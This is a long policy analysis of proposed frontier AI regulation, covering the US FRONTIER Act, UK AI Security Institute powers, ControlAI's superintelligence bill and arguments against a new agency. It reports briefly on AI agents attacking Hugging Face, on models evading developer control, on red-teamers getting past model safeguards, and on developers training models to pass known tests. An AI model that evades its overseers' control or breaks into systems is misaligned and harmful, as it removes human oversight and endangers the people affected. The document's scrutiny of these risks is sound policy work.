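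Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model above the compute threshold. Over three years, Alder earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development, while Birch earned $40 million and spent $1.5 billion. Alder meets both the revenue and spending thresholds for the top tier, so it must fulfill every duty in the table. Birch spent more than the $1 billion required for the middle tier, but its revenue was below the required $50 million, so it stays in the lowest tier. It would stay there even if it spent $15 billion, as long as its revenue remained below that level.

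Birch would have to publish a report when it released a new model, tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents and obey an emergency order. It would not have to adopt a safety framework, hire an auditor or register. If it kept its model in-house, it would have no obligations to the government until something went wrong.

A research laboratory with rich investors and few customers could easily look like Birch. The revenue test presumably exists to spare companies that cannot afford to comply, but a company that has spent $1.5 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Under the spending test, a company with enormous revenue would also escape the higher tiers if it trained a dangerous model cheaply. Counting affiliates prevents some evasion, but the definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a direct parent could argue that the definition excludes it.

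The June draft classified developers by revenue alone. A company needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. Birch would have had no duties under that draft, so the July bill is stricter for companies like Birch.

### What Congress fixes and what the office fills in

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. It gives the Under Secretary what the summary from Trahan's office calls "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing and overseeing the private verifiers, and criteria for when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger new duties. Rules on report formats and redactions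 are optional. The Under Secretary may also raise the thresholds for coverage but may not lower them.

Congress keeps the definition of the danger for itself. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

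- given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The office could not use its rules to extend the bill's definition of the harms it covers. An agent that stole $100,000 from each of 20,000 people would do $2 billion of damage, but a developer could argue that these were 20,000 separate incidents rather than one. The bill also leaves out lost jobs and damage to elections, so people who think those harms matter most will find the office too limited. The fixed definition will probably appeal to those who worry about an agency expanding its own remit.

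The breadth of the authority depends on what "minimum requirements" means. A framework has to cover how the developer sets its risk thresholds, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. If the Under Secretary may only require a framework to address each subject, the office would just check that none is missing. If the Under Secretary may also require the thresholds to be strict enough, the office could set safety standards for the whole industry without issuing licences. The text seems to allow either reading, and a court would have to choose.

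The drafting also has a gap. Section 4 lists what a framework must contain without mentioning the Under Secretary's regulations, and its fines are for violating the section itself. The sponsors' summary assumes that frameworks must conform to the regulations. One added sentence would settle whether they must.

The June draft would have established CAISI, the existing testing centre, in statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce and a mandate to write voluntary guidelines, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The sponsors increased the binding powers in the July bill, but it does not mention CAISI, authorises no comparable sum and omits the draft's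 protections for whistleblowers, who are among the more likely sources of early warning.

### Checking compliance and checking adequacy

The bill requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Because a company with a weak framework could pass this audit, very large developers must also retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill does not require anyone outside the company to make that judgement for developers in the middle tier.

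Unlike the licensing proposals, the proposal for a smaller office defines when safeguards are good enough. They are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. One natural reading is a comparison of expected values. On that reading, a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm would pass, because the expected harm is only $100 billion. Many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable whatever the benefits, particularly as the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

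Another weakness of the test is that it compares totals. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 million would halve the risk in this example. The model passes without it, so the definition does not require it. A better test would compare the benefit of each further safeguard with its cost. A very profitable model can also carry more risk than a less profitable one and still pass, and the developer will usually supply the profit forecast.

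To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan that covers its tests, its methods for keeping up with the technology, its procedure for prescribing corrections and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary must then find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Tests can miss so much that a strict reading of this standard might disqualify every applicant. In that case, developers would never have to hire an IVO, because that duty starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take the work.

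Even if all goes well, the rules take about six months, developers then have a year after the first licence, and the first assessment can take another six months. An IVO might therefore not have to report on anything until about two years after enactment. If the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete kept doubling every five months, the rate AISI measured, it would grow nearly thirtyfold in that time.

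Deadlines are much shorter once the system is running. The IVO has access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any faults, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report it. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

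Releasing a model does not start these deadlines. If a developer released a new model the day after an assessment, the IVO would have to report before the next cycle only if it concluded that an earlier finding no longer held or if the Under Secretary demanded a special assessment. The bill relies on continuing supervision, whereas a licensing law would require approval before release.

The largest gap is that no clause obliges a developer to make the corrections that the IVO recommends after a bad report. The developer must describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take", and can be fined for failing to answer, but it could publish its own failing assessment and carry on. Publicity might be enough to stop a company that sells to banks and hospitals from doing so. If not, the Under Secretary can order another assessment, but the government cannot compel corrections unless catastrophe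 is imminent, when the Secretary can issue an emergency order.

The bill gives an IVO good reason to point out faults. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. Lawsuits would add little pressure, since an IVO is immune from claims over catastrophic losses unless a victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. There is a reasonable case for the immunity, because an auditing firm could never pay for a catastrophe, and few firms would take the work if one missed fault could bankrupt them.

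### Stopping a model

The June draft's table of contents lists no emergency power, but one takes up about a fifth of the July bill's text. It allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The power extends to all three tiers, so it covers Birch as well as Alder.

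The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination of danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days after receiving it to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The government must show adequate evidence at the hearing. A developer that applies on the tenth day might get its decision on the fortieth, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary has to meet that deadline because a final order can be issued only while a provisional one is in force, and a second provisional order on the same conduct requires materially different facts.

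A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding on the current facts. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, so an order could last for years if the danger persisted. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

No court may review a provisional order until a final order follows, unless the developer brings a constitutional claim. If the Secretary stopped a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, the company might never learn whether the order had been lawful. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise contrary to law, and the order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. These limits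 are severe for the developer, but supporters can fairly reply that an emergency power would not be much use if any company could suspend it by filing a lawsuit.

Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison. Alder's revenue averages about $5.5 million a day, so the penalty could exceed everything it earned. The maximum for most breaches of the reporting and verification duties is $1 million a day, a little under a fifth of Alder's revenue, which would hurt the company but not ruin it. A developer that merely fails to register pays $10,000 a day, which might be too little to matter to Alder.

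The bill also restricts the government. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Recent events explain why companies might want that. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then fully rescinded the controls at the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Under the bill, officials who feared an imminent catastrophe would have to give written reasons, offer a hearing and accept an expiry date. They could still act outside the procedure by citing a different ground, such as keeping a model away from a foreign adversary.

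The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the probable limits of the power. OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had lost control of a frontier model, a duty that covers internal tests as well as released products. It is less clear that the Secretary could have issued an emergency order, which requires finding a present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Agents that can break into one platform might do that much damage to another, but OpenAI could have argued that no such harm was imminent. An order to keep the test environment isolated would have suited the case better, but the July bill does not provide for one. In August, Subramanyam was seeking new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

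### State laws and the price of a national standard

Many in the industry want a federal bill mainly because it would preempt, or displace, state law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. In its summary, Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this section targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, enforce general laws and decide what their own agencies buy.

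The clause covers state regulations and orders as well as statutes. The state office that oversees frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act therefore could not use its rules to add duties on transparency, auditing or reporting, however much rulemaking power New York law gives it. It is less clear whether the clause would block the emergency shutdown power that the California governor's advisers want, because that power is not obviously a matter of transparency, auditing or reporting.

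The bill blocks state rules for more developers and models than it regulates. The ban protects any developer of any AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations and the heavier ones apply only at the money thresholds. A state could not require Birch to hire a safety auditor, even though federal law would not either. A model trained with 10^25 operations would be exempt from both state and federal disclosure rules on catastrophic risk. For these companies, preemption would replace fifty state standards with no federal one, although supporters of limited federal rules often present it as replacing fifty standards with one.

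The June draft's preemption was broader, covering state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but it would have expired after three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) records a safety group's immediate objection that the plan did too little about advanced AI. Sacha Haworth, director of the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it, fearing that companies would use the provision in court against other state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July bill partly answers this complaint by narrowing the subject to three areas, but its preemption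 has no expiry date.

The industry's case for one rulebook rests mainly on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings depend on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if the estimate is right, it has little bearing on this bill, which would leave most state AI laws in place because they have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

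### Trahan's revision of November 2026

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The revised bill would create an Office of AI Security led by a Senate-confirmed head, let the government issue corrective orders, and make the federal standard a minimum.

Corrective orders would let the office act when an assessment is inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent. They would make the office noticeably stronger, although how much would depend on the conditions for issuing an order and how a company can appeal. Under the July bill, the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. Requiring confirmation would give senators a say in who holds this power.

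What Trahan calls "floor preemption" would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who decides which law is more protective. A state law that required two audits a year but exempted companies with less than $1 billion in revenue would be stricter than the federal bill for some developers and looser for others. A court could compare the laws provision by provision, keeping the two audits and striking the exemption, or weigh them as wholes, which would be much less predictable.

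A federal floor solves the problem of companies like Birch, since a state could extend its audits to them. It also removes most of what the industry hoped to gain, because a developer would have to satisfy both the federal law and whichever state was strictest on each point. California could in effect set the national standard. Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, which the original bill addresses only through its general duties on internal use.

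### Other bills and the companies' positions

Several other efforts are competing for the same votes. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Beyer also co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose more than two dozen members from both parties plan to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

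Senate Republican leader John Thune had been working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risk. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had asked the committee's Republicans for proposals in June. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that in late July he postponed the committee's work on AI bills until September because senators could not agree on a bipartisan package. Those talks will matter somewhat less in January, when Democrats take over the Senate's agenda and committee chairs, though any bill will still need Republican votes.

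The leading developers have moved towards binding rules without again asking for a licensing agency. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. In June, according to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, responded to Trump's executive order on voluntary reviews by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Anthropic has since drafted its own bill. Mandatory testing is a middle position. It requires developers to let outsiders examine their models, but does not by itself determine who may act on a bad result. The FRONTIER Act's verification system has the same weakness, and agreement on testing could easily hide disagreement about who should have that power.

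### The votes

Like S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass by early January. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats in the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, so they can pass a bill in that chamber without Republican votes. They may first have to settle who writes it. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

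The 56 Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in mandatory frameworks for frontier developers, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

Preemption makes those four Republican votes harder to find. In February the White House opposed a Utah Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports, calling it "unfixable", and in March it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It may have objected to states acting at all. If so, Trump might sign a bill that preempts state laws, like the July version, and veto one that lets stronger state laws stand. But a broad ban on state action is not a reliable way to win Republican votes either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove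 a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Even if every Democrat voted in favour, reaching the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

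## The case for giving the UK AI Security Institute a basis in law

Britain already has experts at AISI, whereas the American bills would create an office before finding experts to staff it. But ministers set AISI up by their own decision, and no Act of Parliament defines its purpose or powers. People who want to change this usually ask for a "statutory footing". That could mean protection from ministers, a right to test models, or power over the companies that build them, and an Act could grant any of these without the others.

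### Protection, access and enforcement

Because AISI rests on an executive decision, a minister can change it with an announcement. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it and narrowed its purpose at a security conference in Munich in February 2025. At its launch, the institute was supposed to explore every kind of risk, including bias and misinformation. Under the new name it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to a government press release that eWeek quotes. Kyle (2025) explained the change to the chair of the Commons science committee in *Letter AI Security Institute*, ten days after announcing it.

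In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department that housed AISI and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, objected that such a reorganisation takes a year, which he equated with three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

If AISI were established by statute, a minister who wanted to abolish it or rewrite its purpose would normally have to ask Parliament. Depending on the statute's terms, its director might also be able to publish findings without a minister's consent. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that at the end of November 2026 Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks. A less worried prime minister could have kept the letter private. Statutory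 protection would still have limits, since ministers would probably set the budget and a government with a majority could repeal the Act.

AISI would need a power to compel access to models that companies preferred to withhold, because protection from ministers would not provide that access. With this power, AISI could name a model and a date, decide which tests to run, and seek a penalty if the company refused. The power could extend to models that a developer runs only internally.

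A tester can find a fault but have no power to get it fixed, so enforcement is a further step. In June 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch. The peer said that some of the weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models regardless. The peer wanted AISI to have statutory power to delay or prevent such a launch. In her reply, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not address the claim about their release. She said that sector regulators were best placed to handle AI risks.

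If the peer's account is right, AISI already had the access it needed, so a right to demand access would have changed nothing. With enforcement powers, it could have ordered Anthropic to repair the weakness before launching in Britain. But *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile republished by The Indian Express, reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. If any such gap were enough to block a release, AISI would have to block all of these models. An Act that gave it enforcement powers would therefore have to specify how serious a weakness must be to block a release, or let someone else decide.

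The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report also separates access from enforcement. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and lists the lack of statutory powers for model access separately from the lack of a power to stop a model.

### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's original plan focused mainly on AI companies. A ministerial statement from early 2025, published by UK Parliament, repeated a commitment from the party's 2024 manifesto and that year's King's Speech to impose binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful systems. The legislation would build on voluntary promises that companies had made at a summit in Seoul. It would also "strengthen the role" of the institute, which could have meant any of the three things above.

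Soon after taking office in 2024, Kyle told executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and other companies that the bill would focus on large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. It would also turn the institute into an "arm's length government body", eWeek reports. Such a body has some independence from ministers but need not have any power over companies, so Kyle's description left open what powers of access and enforcement the institute would have.

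The government then turned towards growth, publishing a plan for AI in January 2025 that concentrated on innovation. The following month it declined to sign an international pledge on AI at a summit in Paris. eWeek saw this as openness to Silicon Valley investment, though the government denied aligning itself with Washington. When a Conservative peer raised cross-sector legislation in April 2025, Lord Vallance, the science minister, assured him that the government was "most certainly not going backwards".

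Parliamentarians then asked ministers about their plans for AISI. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give it statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, meaning wherever an organisation such as a bank or hospital uses them. In October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions. Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described AISI as committed to "rigorous, scientific research" and repeated that existing regulators should oversee most systems at the point of use. In April 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave much the same answer to a question about requiring independent safety assessments, and said that AISI's role was to build an evidence base.

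These answers don't rule out new powers, but they don't really address them either. The manifesto singled out a handful of companies because their models differ from "most AI systems", and a regulator at the point of use sees such a model only after its release.

No AI bill has appeared in the session that opened with the 2026 King's Speech. On 20 May the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons where the bill was, and Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI action plan. In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's pre-release tests had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan answered that a number of those images were already illegal.

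Burnham became prime minister in July, and his ministers have sounded more willing to legislate. In August Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if that seemed the right mechanism, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that in September the government declined to support such a ban but did not rule out narrower measures on national security. A month later Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

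On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to help protect organisations when AI systems escape control. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement. She warned that even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked, such as a hospital, and not on the company whose AI agent broke in.

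By the end of November, Prime Minister Burnham was warning of a "dangerous tipping point". AISI had told him in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a G20 agreement in 2027. One of its principles would be that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. In Britain, however, 10 Downing Street's announcement describes him asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation. The only bill it committed the government to passing was the cyber security bill. Burnham is therefore seeking international agreement on outside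 checks that British law does not require.

### What others have drafted

The oldest rival design is a private member's bill that Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced in November 2023. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024) describes how the bill would have created an AI Authority as a standalone regulator and required organisations that develop, deploy or use AI to have an AI officer. A building society that used a model to sort its post might have needed one. That breadth makes sense if the worry is unfair or careless use of AI across the economy, but it would have given the regulator much to do besides testing frontier models.

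Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the committee wanted the bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of the threat AI systems pose to human rights. AISI would currently be an odd choice as that regulator, because Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus. Ministers would have to widen its remit again or create a second body.

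Rather than wait for an AI bill, several peers have tried to amend the cyber security bill. Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, citing the Hugging Face attack. One of them, according to UK Parliament's amendment list, would insert AISI's name after the Information Commission's in a clause on digital service providers. A mention in one clause would not protect AISI from abolition. Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience, a single regulator that could recommend adding sectors to the bill as threats emerge. The bill covers 12 sectors of national infrastructure, which he considers too few. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government has so far rejected the idea of a single regulator.

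In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed an amendment in May to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install shutdown mechanisms, hold regular emergency exercises and improve their safeguards before restarting, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. They could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government later rejected the idea. The power could have stopped a rogue system running on British hardware, but not one attacking Britain from a data centre abroad.

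In September, Sobel put forward a far more drastic measure, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban anyone in the UK from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for life. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) compares the bill with a similar American one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

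Since nobody can inspect a system that does not exist yet, the bill also regulates what it calls precursors. The Home Secretary could require large suppliers of computing power to record who their customers are, how much each one uses and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models materially better at four skills:

- breaking into computer systems
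- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

Using AI systems to carry out AI research with little human direction would be a crime in itself.

Ordinary frontier models are already improving at some of these skills, and companies often want them to. Clause 7 treats work designed to materially improve any of the four skills as facilitating the development of superintelligence. A London company that trained a model to find holes in its clients' networks could arguably face the same penalty as one that set out to build superintelligence. The sponsors may think that is the right result, but it would make the bill much closer to a ban on frontier development in Britain than its title suggests.

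The enforcement powers are also wider than those in the FRONTIER Act. Inspectors could enter business premises, require access to an AI system and test it. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that seemed likely to break the law and to contribute to superintelligence. If a model's capabilities posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction even to a developer that had broken no rule. A direction could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. The bill provides no hearing, so a company that disagreed would probably have to seek judicial review.

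AISI does not appear in the draft. The Home Secretary could designate a public authority to enforce the law, and AISI would be an obvious candidate, but the Home Secretary would remain responsible and could still use the same powers directly. If designated, AISI could enforce the law but would gain no protection from ministers. The draft also contains a wrong cross-reference that might matter in court. The clause that sets fines for neglecting the precautions refers to clause 13(7), which is about the Home Secretary's own reviews, while the offence is in clause 13(9).

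The bill would not criminalise work done entirely abroad. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the other leading Western developers are American, so the bill would not cover most frontier training unless other countries passed similar laws. It therefore requires the government to seek an international ban. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one lacks government support.

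### Why companies might have to be compelled

The argument for compelling companies to give AISI access to their models is that voluntary access can shrink or disappear when AISI most needs it. In September 2026, for example, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to some American organisations. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get OpenAI and Anthropic's next models either.

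By then the reason was public. The White House had asked for US agencies to see new models first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that an American official told Politico this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It also reports that De Zoete noted in the letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either US officials had finished reviewing Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, or the policy was newer than the American official suggested.

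When access resumed in October, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He avoided promising that access would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", he said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

This episode supports compulsion less than it first appears to. Anthropic seems to have withheld Mythos 5.1 because the US government wanted it to, and a British statute could not have overruled the White House. Anthropic would have had to choose between a British penalty and angering an administration that had used export controls against it three months earlier. If the British duty applied only to models released in the UK, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1.

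Still, a legal duty would help in more ordinary cases. Companies can limit voluntary access without refusing it, for example by sending a model three days before launch when the testers need three weeks. Few people outside AISI would find out, and AISI might hesitate to complain publicly about a company whose next model it hoped to test. A statute could require a minimum testing period. It would also put rivals on equal terms, because under a voluntary system a company that submits to long and embarrassing tests may lose ground to one that doesn't.

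IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that ministers have suggested they could legislate if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. That threat may help to keep companies cooperative, but carrying it out would be slow. If Parliament needed a year to pass a bill, three generations of models would come out in the meantime, on Tarassenko's estimate. A power already in law, which AISI used only after a company refused to cooperate, would work much faster.

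### What compulsion might cost

AISI needs a developer's cooperation as well as a copy of its model. Testers work faster if the company's engineers explain how the safeguards work and where they suspect weaknesses, and the tests do most good if the company then acts on the results. Xander Davies, who leads a team at AISI that attacks models to find their faults, told the New York Times that his team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. He said the team passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

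An engineer who might be giving evidence to a prosecutor would probably say less and let the lawyers answer. A statute can require a company to supply documents and technical help, but it is much harder to require its staff to share useful hunches. The minister who answered the Lords in June made a related argument, that developers respect AISI and that this "is why it has early access".

That access has been unusually wide. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Narayan says Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Britain could lose some of this access if the US government saw a compulsory testing law as an attack on American firms.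 Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as carefully balancing its relations with the leading AI powers against the growing calls for regulation.

ControlAI's bill shows how compulsion could damage the exchange that Davies describes. An inspector could order a company not to watch or record a test, or keep the detailed results. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a developer that knows the test can train its next model to pass it. But the developer will struggle to repair a particular fault if it receives only a general conclusion. To encourage candour, however, the bill would require the government to create a scheme so that companies could report accidents with less fear of prosecution, provided they had taken the prescribed precautions.

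The worry about trust applies much more strongly to enforcement than to access. Britain's air accident investigators can compel evidence, but they exist to find causes rather than to assign blame, and a separate body regulates the airlines. Parliament could likewise give AISI a right to test models and leave penalties to another regulator, which is roughly the Commons committee's design. This seems the most defensible way to put AISI on a statutory footing, though it would work only with clear rules about what AISI passes on. Companies would treat AISI as part of the regulator if every finding went straight there, but if AISI could pass on nothing, it might know that a model was dangerous and be unable to tell the one body that could stop it. A sensible rule might let AISI keep routine faults between itself and the developer for a fixed period, and require it to report immediately anything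 that could cause mass casualties.

It is uncertain how much less candid companies would be with AISI if it had compulsory powers, because the evidence comes mostly from AISI and from ministers who prefer the present arrangement. A better test is under way at the EU's AI Office, which already has such powers. If the same companies answer the Office through lawyers while their engineers go on talking freely to AISI, the argument from trust will look much stronger.

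## The case against a new agency

Opponents of a new agency agree on little else. The Trump administration and several free-market think tanks want less AI regulation overall. Some computer scientists and legal scholars want outsiders to examine AI companies more closely, but doubt that a licensing agency would do it well. Some objections apply only to licensing, while others would apply to any office that wrote rules for developers.

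### Regulating AI where people use it

Congress usually creates an agency because a job needs specialised knowledge. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) that AI does not fit this pattern. An agency could usefully gather people who know how models work, but deciding whether to restrict a particular use takes knowledge of that use. The risks of AI in policing have little in common with its risks in video games, and the people who understand those risks already work in dozens of agencies. A regulator with authority over every use would have to duplicate much of the government, and Thierer and Chilson warn that it would become a "shadow legislator".

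*Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*, a paper from the free-market R Street Institute, points out that Congress never set up a "Federal Computer Commission", even though computers changed almost every industry. Existing agencies and courts adapted instead. Some of those agencies, including the regulators of cars, medicines and consumer products, can order unsafe goods off the market.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is probably the best example for opponents of a new agency. According to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024), the FDA approved its first medical device using machine learning in 1995 and had approved 950 AI devices by August 2024. An FDA examiner knows which patients a device is for and what counts as a wrong diagnosis.

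British ministers use similar reasoning when they tell Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The case is stronger than their short answers suggest. If a bank unfairly refuses a loan, the customer needs a remedy whether the decision came from a frontier model, an old statistical formula or a clerk. Lending rules can cover all three, and they don't go out of date when the bank changes its software.

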